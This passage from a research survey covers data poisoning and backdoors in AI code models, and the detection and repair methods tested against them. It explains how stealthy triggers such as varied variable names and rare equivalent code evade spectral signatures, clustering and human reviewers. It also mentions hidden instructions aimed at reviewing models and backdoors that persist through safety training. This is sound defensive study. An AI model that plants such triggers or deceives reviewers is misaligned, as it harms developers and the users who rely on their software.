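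Security training didn't clearly help. None of the eight security specialists who had a poisoned tool used a safe encryption key, compared with two of the 12 other developers. This suggests that knowing about a flaw isn't enough to make someone look for it, though the groups were too small to show that specialists do worse. One specialist said he was in too much of a hurry to write secure code. The developers were working on an exercise, and they might take more care with their own company's product.

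Even people who are looking for a flaw often miss it. Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, most of them computer science students, and asked them to find the insecure lines in two snippets. About 41% found the problem with a key, 18% found the one with AES encryption, and 8% found both.

The CodeBreaker study included a smaller experiment in which ten programmers, six of them with security experience, used a poisoned model to build a web page. The model's suggestions contained the disguised template call and a second flaw. Nine programmers accepted at least one of these flaws, and the tenth edited the suggestions but left a flaw in. The programmers accepted the clean model's code about as readily, although a test with ten people could only have detected a large difference.

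Both experiments measured whether the person writing the code accepted a flaw, not whether a colleague would have caught it later. They also used small models that suggested a few lines at a time, so the acceptance rates may not hold for current assistants. The risk could be higher with a coding agent that changes many files at once, because the reviewer has more to read and didn't write any of it.

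*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over inspection from people altogether. The one advantage it concedes to people is that they usually say when they are unsure about a change, while a model may approve it without comment.

### Ordinary flaws as cover

Even a team that finds the unsafe template call may not suspect an attack, because clean models write insecure code too.

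In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) had nine models write about 331,000 C programs. They removed near-copies and checked the remaining 310,531 with formal verification, which tries to prove whether a particular fault can occur. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. Only 8% passed every check, and the verification tool couldn't decide on another 27% in the time allowed. The models had similar weaknesses, with vulnerability rates between 51% and 67%.

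"Vulnerable" is a broad category here. The tool found three vulnerabilities in a short GPT-4 program that adds two numbers. The most common fault, at 38% of the total, was using a pointer that might not point to anything, which often just crashes the program. The models were also older, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The 62% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model writes a flaw that an attacker could use, and it doesn't measure how often one writes the unsafe template call.

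Newer models did only slightly better in the study by Blain and Noiseux. They tested seven, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and flagged 55.8% of 3,500 outputs as vulnerable. The prompts were chosen for tasks where security matters, so this rate should be higher than for everyday code. Their tool formally proved only 1,055 of the flaws and found the rest by matching patterns. In a smaller test with 50 prompts, asking for secure code lowered the average share of flagged outputs from 64.8% to 60.8%.

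With so many ordinary flaws, one insecure completion is very weak evidence of poisoning. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned. When the trigger is present, a poisoned model writes insecure code 95% of the time, and a clean model writes it 30% of the time. If a developer with the trigger in their code gets an insecure completion, the probability that the model is poisoned is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.30) ≈ 0.003

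Among a million models, 950 poisoned ones and 299,700 clean ones would write the insecure code. A model that writes it therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being poisoned, up from 0.1% before its code was seen.

These numbers are invented, and they overstate how much a developer can learn from one insecure completion, because they apply only when the trigger is present. If the trigger appears in only one prompt in ten and the poisoned model otherwise behaves like a clean one, the poisoned model writes insecure code 36.5% of the time overall. One insecure completion then raises the probability of poisoning only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

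A rare flaw is stronger evidence of poisoning than a common one. If a clean model wrote this flaw only 1% of the time, one occurrence with the trigger present would raise the probability that the model is poisoned to about 9%. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion therefore has a reason to choose a flaw that clean models often write.

Seeing a model repeat the same insecure completion may be hardly more informative than seeing it once, because a clean model that has learned a bad habit from public code will also repeat it. With the original numbers, six insecure completions in a row would raise the probability that the model is poisoned to about 50% only if each one were independent of the others.

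The team needs a reason to look for the cause in the model or its training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing a bad completion to the poisoned examples behind it, but even this method starts only after a user reports the completion.

### Failures that don't show up in the code

Some attacks give a team even less to notice. When an adversarial example fools a defect detector, the detector labels a defective function safe. Its output is the same as for a function that really is safe, so the team has no warning to investigate.

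Developers notice a detector's false alarms because they read the flagged code and find nothing wrong, but they notice a missed flaw only if something else reveals it. A team that judges its detector by developers' complaints will therefore hear a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about missed flaws, and may respond by making the detector less sensitive.

Measured accuracy can also mislead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study in which a code model's F1 score on a common test of vulnerability detection fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicates and wrong labels from the test. In another study it cites, trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict on whether code was vulnerable in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model, but a team's usual reports don't show this weakness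 in any model.

If an attacker gets a model to print a password from its training data, no program changes, so there is nothing to test, scan or review. Scanners that search a team's code for passwords and keys can catch a key that an assistant writes into a file, but not one that a model reveals in a chat. The key's owner may never have used the model and may learn of the leak only when someone uses the key. The model's provider might have a record of the conversation, but the request could look like any other request for code.

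### Does a second model help?

A team can have a second model review the first model's code, but the review helps less if both models make the same mistakes.

Ghanem gives a formula for this, based on older research into software reliability. For a programming task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the writing model produces a flaw and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewing model misses it. If E means the average over all tasks, the share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both models is

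E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the writer tends to produce them. Suppose the writer produces a flaw in 20% of tasks and the reviewer's average miss rate is also 20%. If the two rates were unrelated, a flaw would get through in 4% of tasks. But suppose half the tasks are easy and neither model ever fails on them, while on the hard half both rates are 40%. A flaw then gets through in 16% of the hard tasks, or 8% of all tasks, and the covariance is the extra 4 percentage points.

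Ghanem cites a classic experiment in which 27 programs that people wrote independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. He argues that models may share even more failures, because even models from different companies learn from much of the same public code.

Research on general-purpose models gives this argument some support. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because most of the questions in the study were multiple choice, and two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

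Whether a reviewing model catches a planted defect also depends on how the attacker planted it. If someone altered one downloadable model, a reviewing model from elsewhere won't have learned the planted behaviour. If the attacker poisoned public code, both models may have trained on it, and the reviewer may have learned that the unsafe template call is normal. Ghanem lists this risk but doesn't measure it. He also has a wider claim, that models fail together when they write, defend and test software, which he describes as a hypothesis.

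A model can recognise a flaw in code it wrote. When Blain and Noiseux gave models their own flawed code and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 of 89 cases. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its cases and GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. So training on insecure code doesn't always stop a model from recognising it, at least when the prompt mentions security. But every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

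False alarms are a problem for models that review code. In the CodeBreaker study, GPT-4 flagged as vulnerable 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used the same ordinary features as some of the study's disguised code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that detailed prompts can lead models to find errors in correct code. A reviewer that suggests changes can also break a working program. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore evaluates reviewers by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, counting both the errors they fix and the errors they introduce.

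Song compared adding a second review from the same model with adding one from a different model. The reviewers checked ten code modules and 20 tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Song found no significant difference between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better on its own than the original model. Some of the same-model records are also of uncertain quality. Song excluded one batch because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and couldn't verify the rest. The result supports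 trying a strong second model, but even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors, which nobody had tried to disguise.

Disguised flaws are harder to detect. The CodeBreaker researchers tested two other models on 30 flaws they had disguised to evade GPT-4. Llama 3 caught one and Gemini Advanced caught five. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones might do much better. *The End of Code Review* cites recent tests in which the latest models beat traditional static analysers at finding vulnerabilities.

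It also recommends using several reviewing models and requiring all of them to approve a change. This makes it harder for a flaw to get through but increases false alarms. If three reviewers each independently rejected 10% of good changes, together they would block 27%. An attacker who can submit code can also hide instructions in it for the reviewing models, and the same instructions might work on all three.

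Adding a different kind of check, such as a static analyser, may help more than adding another model. Poisoned training data can't change the analyser's rules, so an analyser with a rule against the plain template call will flag it even if every model in the process has learned to treat it as normal.

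## Can a poisoned model or dataset be detected?

A developer who has collected a dataset can look for poisoned examples before training on it. Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't see its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. Both searches have to work before anyone has noticed a problem.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018 to find poisoned images, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi later adapted the method to code. It relies on the model's internal representation of each example, the list of numbers that the model computes from the code on the way to an answer. If *R*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the representation of example *i*, the steps are:

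1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Run every example through the model and record *R*(*x*<sub>i</sub>).
3. Subtract the average representation, *R̄*, from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary the most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, *s*<sub>i</sub> = ((*R*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

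The projection measures how far an example lies from the average in direction *v*, and the example's score is the square of that distance. Suppose nine clean examples sit at 0 along this direction and one poisoned example sits at 10. The average is 1, so each clean example scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81.

The method assumes that poisoned examples have something in common that puts them in the same unusual place. It also assumes that they are numerous enough, or far enough out, to affect which direction varies the most. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and their average representation lies a distance *d* from the clean average, the gap between the two groups adds

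ε(1 − ε)*d*²

to the variance in that direction. With 5% of the data poisoned, this is about 0.05*d*². With 0.1%, it is about 0.001*d*², so the gap would have to be seven times as wide to stand out equally well. This is a problem for the defender, because the attacks by Souly and colleagues worked with a far smaller share than that.

Code varies in more ways than images do, and poison may show up in several directions at once, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored examples on several directions instead of one. The developer still has to decide how many examples to remove without knowing how many are poisoned.

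### Clusters and odd words

Activation clustering uses similar numbers but groups the examples instead of scoring them. A model should base its answer on what the code does for a clean example and on the trigger for a poisoned one, so the two kinds of example should activate different parts of the network. The method records the activity in the model's last hidden layer, compresses it to a few numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the smaller group should contain about 5% of the examples, and most of those should be poisoned.

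Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*. With 5% of their data poisoned, the smaller group contained between 36% and 48% of all examples, and at most 12% of that group was poisoned. This was true even for simple triggers that other methods detected easily.

A third method, ONION, looks for words that seem out of place. A language model calculates the perplexity of an input, *p*<sub>0</sub>, and then its perplexity with word *i* removed, *p*<sub>i</sub>. The word's suspicion score is

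*f*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>

A high score means the input is much easier to predict without the word. Researchers designed ONION for English prose. It checks inputs to a deployed model and deletes the most suspicious words before the model processes them.

Harmless code contains many words that a language model predicts poorly, such as abbreviations and names used in only one project. When the trigger was the same line of dead code (code that never runs) in every program, only 42% of ONION's top-ranked words belonged to it. Deleting a single word still stopped that attack almost every time, perhaps because the model had learned the line as a whole.

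### Triggers that change with each program

Yang and colleagues designed an attack, AFRAIDOOR, to test what happens when poisoned examples have less in common. Its trigger is a set of variable names that differs from program to program. An adversarial attack on a separate, small model chooses the names.

They poisoned 5% of a training set of 300,000 Python functions, then used spectral signatures to remove as many examples as they had poisoned. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that the method found, averaged over versions that used one, two and three directions.

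| Trigger | Summarising functions | Naming functions |
|---|---|---|
| The same dead code each time | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dead code that varies | 95.0% | 74.5% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 1.4% | 29.8% |

Removing 5% of the examples at random would have found about 5% of the poison, so on summaries the method did worse than chance against AFRAIDOOR.

Yang and colleagues then trained new models on the filtered data and also blocked suspicious inputs. The dead-code attacks, which had always worked, succeeded only 10% to 12% of the time. AFRAIDOOR's success rate fell from 96% to 93% for summaries and from 98% to 77% for names.

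Poisoned examples were harder to find when they made up a smaller share of the dataset, as the variance formula predicts. When 0.5% of the examples were poisoned, spectral signatures on both tasks found none of the poisoned examples that used varied dead code.

Yang and colleagues also asked three software engineers to inspect the data by hand. Each looked through 375 examples for each kind of trigger, knowing what a backdoor was but not what to look for. They found every example with fixed dead code and 89% of those with varied dead code, but only 4% of those with AFRAIDOOR's triggers. About 97% of the examples they flagged in the AFRAIDOOR set were clean, and they spent 126 minutes on that set, compared with 44 on the one with fixed dead code.

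One engineer noticed an exception-handling statement he had seen before, then used his editor's search function to find every copy. So the engineers relied on repetition, much as spectral signatures do. Three people are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the difference between 100% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Rare ways of writing ordinary code

Developers could disrupt all of these triggers by removing dead code and renaming variables throughout a dataset. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests triggers that would survive both steps. The attack replaces a common code construct with a rarer equivalent, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop. The trigger is a working part of the program, so a tool that looks for useless code won't find it.

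In this December 2025 study, Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and tried four detection methods: spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer ones. The table shows results averaged across all four.

| Trigger | CodeT5: poison found | CodeT5: clean code flagged | StarCoder: poison found | StarCoder: clean code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 52.1% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 3.3% |
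| Extra letters in names | 64.4% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 9.0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 66.3% | 1.9% | 58.4% | 4.2% |
| Rare equivalent code | 18.4% | 8.7% | 21.1% | 9.8% |

If 100 examples in a dataset of 1,000 were poisoned with rare equivalent code, then at the CodeT5 rates a developer would throw out 18 of them along with 79 clean examples, and would keep the other 82.

AFRAIDOOR looks far less stealthy in the study by Ye and colleagues than in the one by Yang and colleagues. In the Ye study, spectral signatures alone found 82% of its poisoned examples on CodeT5 and 44% on StarCoder. That study used twice as much poison, different tasks and mostly different models, and any of these could explain the gap. A detection rate therefore applies to one combination of attack, model and dataset, and a single figure is weak evidence of how well a detector works in general.

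Results for human reviewers also differ. Ye and colleagues had two groups of ten people vote on 50 examples for each trigger, about a quarter of them poisoned. The groups found 58% and 75% of the poisoned examples made with AFRAIDOOR, and 42% and 50% of those that used rare but equivalent code. The task was probably much easier than reading through a real dataset, because the reviewers voted and a large share of the examples were poisoned.

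A developer can also try to destroy a trigger without finding it, by rewriting all the training code in one style. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 7%, but only because the new style replaced the pattern that served as the trigger. Imposing an unrelated style made no difference, and imposing the trigger's own style raised the rate to 99%. When ten language models rewrote the code instead, they removed the older triggers from 78–100% of examples, but the rare equivalents from only 48–77%. Rewriting millions of files this way would also be expensive.

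### Poison with no trigger

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tried to detect the trigger-free attack of Cotroneo and colleagues. The attack's poisoned examples have only insecure code in common, and the vulnerabilities take many forms.

Improta fine-tuned three small models on 1,200 examples, 5% to 20% of them poisoned. The best F1 score for detecting the poisoned examples was 0.34 with spectral signatures and 0.40 with activation clustering. Both scores came from the runs with 20% poison, where flagging every example would score 0.33.

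F1 slightly understates how well spectral signatures performed here, because half of the examples the method flagged in its best run were poisoned. On CodeBERT, though, only 3% of flagged examples were poisoned, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. Activation clustering flagged between 1% and 61% of a clean dataset, depending on the settings and the model.

Semgrep, a static analyser that examines the code rather than the model, did better. With 20% poison, it found 149 of the 240 poisoned examples and raised 38 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.70. With 5% poison, it found 35 of 60 but raised 80 false alarms, and its F1 fell to 0.40. Semgrep checks each example separately, so it finds roughly the same share of poisoned examples however many there are. But as the poisoning rate falls, a developer must read more false alarms for each real find, and that number would grow further at the rates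 below 3% where Cotroneo and colleagues' attack already worked.

Semgrep also seems to react partly to the subject of the code. It flagged 91 examples when all 1,200 were clean. When insecure versions replaced 240 of the safe ones, the false alarms dropped to 38, which suggests that about 53 of the original 91 came from those 240 safe versions.

These flaws were undisguised, and a disguise like CodeBreaker's would make a static analyser less useful. The experiment was also small, and its models had around 200 million parameters, so it gives little idea of how well the methods would work on a large model's training data.

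### Finding the planted code without the trigger

Someone testing a finished model doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possible one. BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025 for general language models, avoids this problem by searching for the planted output. A backdoored model has learned that output as a unit, so once it has written the first token, it tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

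BAIT goes through the model's vocabulary one token at a time. It adds the token to the end of several harmless prompts and compares how the model continues them. An ordinary token should lead to different continuations after different prompts. The first token of the planted output should lead to the same one every time. BAIT measures this with a score, *Q*, which is the average of

*p*(*y*<sub>j</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>j−1</sub>)

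over all the prompts *x* and all the positions *j* in a candidate output *y*. A score near 1 means that the model is almost certain of every next token, whatever the prompt.

Yan and colleagues found that BAIT works badly for code. A poisoned model might write the unsafe Flask template call with `order.html` in one file and `index.html` in another, and BAIT may miss the flaw because the wording differs. BAIT can also mistake harmless, repetitive code for a planted output. For example, if a prompt ends with `month`, a clean model may well list January to December whatever came before.

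Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters. It recovered the planted code from only 42.9% of them. When it had to search for the token itself, it also flagged 19 of 27 clean models as poisoned.

### Comparing structure instead of wording

CodeScan, Yan and colleagues' own method, also tries each possible first token but compares the structure of the outputs. The tester names a type of flaw and supplies about 20 ordinary prompts that should lead to secure code. CodeScan adds a token to each prompt and collects the model's outputs. It then parses each line and replaces names and values with placeholders, so that `open("order.html")` and `open("index.html")` become identical.

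Next it groups the outputs by structure, one line at a time. A group counts as dominant if it contains more than five outputs and at least twice as many as the next largest group. Groups of 14, 4 and 2 would pass this test. If no group is dominant, CodeScan calculates the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of outputs in group *i*. Four groups of five have an entropy of 2, the highest possible for four groups, which means that the outputs have no common structure at that line. CodeScan stops following a set of outputs when its entropy exceeds 85% of the maximum.

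GPT-5-mini then checks each recurring structure for the named flaw. This second step clears the list of months.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on three types of flaw and four attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. Its average F1 score was about 0.98 on 111 models of roughly 7 billion parameters. The detailed figures imply that it flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right flaw from 81. It wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models. The study also included six larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters. A scan took just under an hour on average.

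GPT-5-mini accounts for much of the detection performance. A simpler version that skipped the structural comparison and showed GPT-5-mini every batch of outputs had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98, but took three times as long. This simpler version also had help that a real tester would not have, because its results could include outputs that started from the planted code's true first token.

Models have become much better at detecting disguised flaws since 2024. GPT-4 detected only 36% of snippets disguised to fool static analysers and 12% of those disguised to fool GPT-4 itself. GPT-5-mini detected about 95% of both, without a hint about which flaw to look for. Every snippet in this test was vulnerable, so it couldn't measure GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate.

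An attacker can't easily evade CodeScan by using less poisoned data. In one series of tests, CodeScan recovered the planted code even when there was too little poisoned data for the attack to work reliably. Planting several versions of the same flaw was a better tactic. CodeScan missed one of three versions in a single model, but that version was not very effective, appearing among the top five outputs for only two of 20 prompts.

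The main limitation is that the tester has to know what to look for. A team that scans for cross-site scripting and skipped certificate checks won't discover that a model also recommends weak encryption. Another limitation is that all four attacks in the test plant particular pieces of code. Tran and colleagues instead trained each model to write a whole category of flaw, which may leave less recurring structure to find.

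False alarms also matter if poisoned models are rare. The test wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models, or about 7%. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a tester would flag about 74 clean models for every poisoned one. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the test included only 27 clean models.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

CodeScan can show that a model repeatedly writes a particular flaw, but it can't show that anyone intended this. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models trained normally on clean data can behave as if they had backdoors.

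They used trigger inversion, which starts from an answer *y* and works backwards. It searches for the piece of text that pushes clean inputs towards that answer most strongly:

*t*\* = the *t* that minimises the average of *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* ⊕ *t*), *y*)

Here *x* ⊕ *t* is the program *x* with *t* inserted. Defenders normally use this method to recover planted triggers. In a backdoored model, one answer should be much easier to force than the others.

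Chen and colleagues ran the search on unattacked models in 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, and found what they call natural backdoors throughout. For defect detection, the strongest trigger changed 74% of the targeted answers from UniXcoder, 57% from CodeBERT and 10% from CodeT5. For models that summarise or repair code, the rates ranged from 1% to 22%. Planted triggers usually work nearly 100% of the time.

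They trace the problem partly to bias in the training data, where a name may happen to appear mostly in code with one label. In one example, changing `path` to `filename` moved a snippet containing a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth place to second in a search for code that reads credentials from a file.

"Backdoor" may be too strong a word for some of these triggers. Chen and colleagues argue that they differ from ordinary adversarial changes because they reflect patterns in real code. But one of their triggers for CodeBERT was an invented name made of five words, one of which never appears in the dataset, so it looks more like an adversarial example that works on many programs.

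Finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody put it there. An investigator would need to run the same search on clean models of the same design, trained on similar data. A trigger that works 99% of the time would be strong evidence of an attack if those found in clean models reach only 10%, but a 70% success rate on UniXcoder would not be evidence of one.

The model's internal representations can also help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Inputs with planted triggers formed their own clusters in the deeper layers of CodeBERT, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed in with normal ones. A separate cluster therefore suggests a planted trigger, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because the best planted triggers also blend in. This uncertainty lets an attacker blame the training data for a trigger they planted.

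### The case of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a real example of this uncertainty. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, coding tasks with and without details that were irrelevant to the code but that the Chinese government might consider politically sensitive. The model wrote seriously vulnerable code about 19% of the time without these details, and about 27% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

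CrowdStrike suggested that this behavior might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A model that has learned to treat certain subjects negatively could also write worse code when a prompt mentions them. The behavior looks like a backdoor, since an irrelevant phrase makes the code less secure, but CrowdStrike didn't claim that DeepSeek had planted one.

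The size of the effect fits an accident better than a deliberate attack. A rise of eight percentage points would be a poor result for an attacker, since planted triggers in published experiments often work more than 90% of the time. CrowdStrike also tried many phrases, and the largest of many measured differences tends to overstate the true effect. But a weak effect is easier to deny, so its size doesn't rule out a deliberate attack.

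Outsiders can repeat the test because the model's parameters are public. They could also check whether earlier versions behave the same way, which would show roughly when the problem appeared. To learn why, they would probably need the training data and records of how DeepSeek used it, and those aren't public. A company choosing a model doesn't need to decide whether anyone is to blame, since the extra flaws are equally harmful either way.

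### What no test can rule out

Better detectors may find more of these attacks, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

Their first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs to a classifier. An attacker who trains a classifier *f* can hand over an altered version that gives the same answers as *f* unless the input carries a valid digital signature, the kind of code that software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to find any input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe, and that the tester has realistic computing power.

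The second result is stronger but applies only to certain simple models that learn how to combine randomly chosen features. The attacker rigs the random choices. A tester then can't tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the parameters and training data, provided that some specific mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be.

Both results assume that the attacker runs the training. They apply to models that a company downloads or pays someone else to train, but not to models poisoned by an attacker who can only add files to a public dataset. The second proof also doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind current code models. The first works for any classifier, but a tester can still look inside the model for the part that checks signatures.

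A defect detector is the most natural target for this kind of backdoor, because the attacker writes the malicious code and can put the signature in it. The backdoor is less useful against a completion model. Programmers won't type a valid signature by accident, so the attacker would first have to get one into the victim's project.

A backdoor can reach programmers who have no contact with the attacker only if its trigger appears in ordinary work, so a tester can run into it too. If the trigger appears in 1% of normal prompts, the chance that 300 random prompts all miss it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The tester would still have to realise that the insecure code in one of those 300 outputs was more than an ordinary mistake.

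A company that downloads a defect detector from a stranger can't rule out a backdoor that only someone with the key can trigger, no matter how many programs it runs through the detector.

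## What does it take to repair the model and the software it has touched?

A developer can usually fix an ordinary bug by correcting a few lines and releasing an update, but a poisoned code model can't be fixed this way because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together. Even the cheap fine-tuning run in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration trained about 43 million of them. No single parameter represents "unsafe template call", and the parameters that help produce such a call probably also help the model write good code.

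Fixing the model's parameters would not remove the poisoned files from the training data, so the next model trained on that data would learn from them too. It also would not remove the insecure code that users have already accepted into their programs.

### Finding the files responsible

CodeTracer, the tracing method by Gao and colleagues, starts with a prompt and the malicious completion that a user received. The company that fine-tuned the model then searches its fine-tuning data in three stages:

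1. **Summarise the completion.** GPT-4.1 describes the type of flaw, a standard form of the insecure code and other ways of writing it. It also copies out the insecure snippet.
2. **Retrieve similar files.** UniXcoder, a small code model, turns the snippet and every function in the training data into lists of numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. **Judge each file.** GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

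If *c* is the snippet and *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>, … are the functions in a training file *d*, the file's score in the second stage is

score(*d*) = the largest similarity between *c* and any *d*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a file has nine harmless functions with a similarity of 0.2 and one insecure function with a similarity of 0.9. The file scores 0.9, whereas averaging over its functions would give 0.27. An attacker therefore can't hide an insecure function just by surrounding it with harmless ones.

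Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and three flaws: the unsafe template call, a skipped certificate check, and a network service open to connections from anywhere. Each dataset held 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test, while the ten older tracing methods missed at least 17%. Removing the traced files cut the backdoors' success rate from between 17% and 89% of prompts to 3% or less. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

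CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test. These were less than 0.1% of the clean files, but they often outnumbered the poisoned ones. With the plainest version of the template attack, for example, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 good files out of 80,000 does little harm, but a company shouldn't accuse anyone of poisoning because their file was flagged. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* warns that the low false alarm rate means little unless the clean files included plenty of code that resembles the poison.

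Deleting files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so the company also has to fine-tune again from the original pre-trained model. Gao and colleagues assume that the pre-trained model is clean. Someone who downloaded a finished model without its training data can't use CodeTracer.

Because CodeTracer relies on users' reports, an attacker could submit a false one, perhaps to get a competitor's code removed from the dataset. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person check the reports first.

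### Retraining and further training

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to clean the data and retrain from a point before the poison entered. This may take only a few hours if the poison entered during fine-tuning, but if it entered during pre-training, the developer has to repeat the most expensive step in building the model.

A developer may not have to find every poisoned file. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor but 100 were not, so removing 200 of the 250 would probably have prevented it. That threshold applies to one simple attack, though, and a developer wouldn't know the threshold for a real one.

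An option that takes less compute is to train the poisoned model further on clean examples. The best-known evidence against this is the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, in which backdoors survived further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they hid the behaviour more effectively. Backdoors persist partly because, if the trigger never appears in the new training data, changing the model's response to it does not lower the loss.

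In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues got the opposite result with a coding backdoor. They fine-tuned Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano on 1,000 coding examples. A fifth of these paired the same request for encryption code with an insecure answer containing a key the attacker had chosen. The most thoroughly poisoned models reproduced a 100-character key in full. After further training on harmless coding examples, the models reproduced no part of the key, and the perplexity of the malicious answer rose from about 1 to more than 1,000.

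The trigger here was a coding request, so ordinary coding examples may have directly counteracted the planted answer. The test also checked only for the attacker's exact key, so a model that still used an insecure encryption mode with a different fixed key would have counted as repaired.

Other tests have been less encouraging. In the study by Tran and colleagues, further training on secure scripts barely weakened most backdoors triggered by code formatting. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two general models with four billion parameters each, then compared five repair methods. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret API key into code. The table shows the average results.

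| Method | Does the defender need the trigger? | Attack success, Gemma 3 | Attack success, Qwen3 | Change in ability, Gemma 3 | Change in ability, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Training on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Training on clean answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
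| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

CROW trains the model to keep its internal activity similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX makes several backdoored copies of the model to find out which parameters backdoors tend to change, then suppresses those parameters and trains the model further. Results vary widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show, so a company couldn't assume that training on clean data had removed the backdoor in its own model.

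### Editing the weights

NEEDLE, the method by Kim and colleagues, changes the parameters directly, without further training. It runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and records the average internal activity at each layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *b*, which it scales to length 1. If *W* is a table of parameters through which a layer adds to the model's internal activity, the simplest edit is

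*W′* = *W* − *b*(*b*<sup>T</sup>*W*)

The term *b*<sup>T</sup>*W* measures how much *W* can add in the direction *b*, and the edit subtracts that amount. If a layer's contribution were (3, 5) and *b* pointed along the first coordinate, the edited layer would contribute (0, 5). The prompt still contains the trigger, but the edited layers no longer add to the activity that leads to the planted response.

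The simple edit also weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse them. In one test on Gemma, the edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE adjusts the edit to preserve four directions linked to refusal, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

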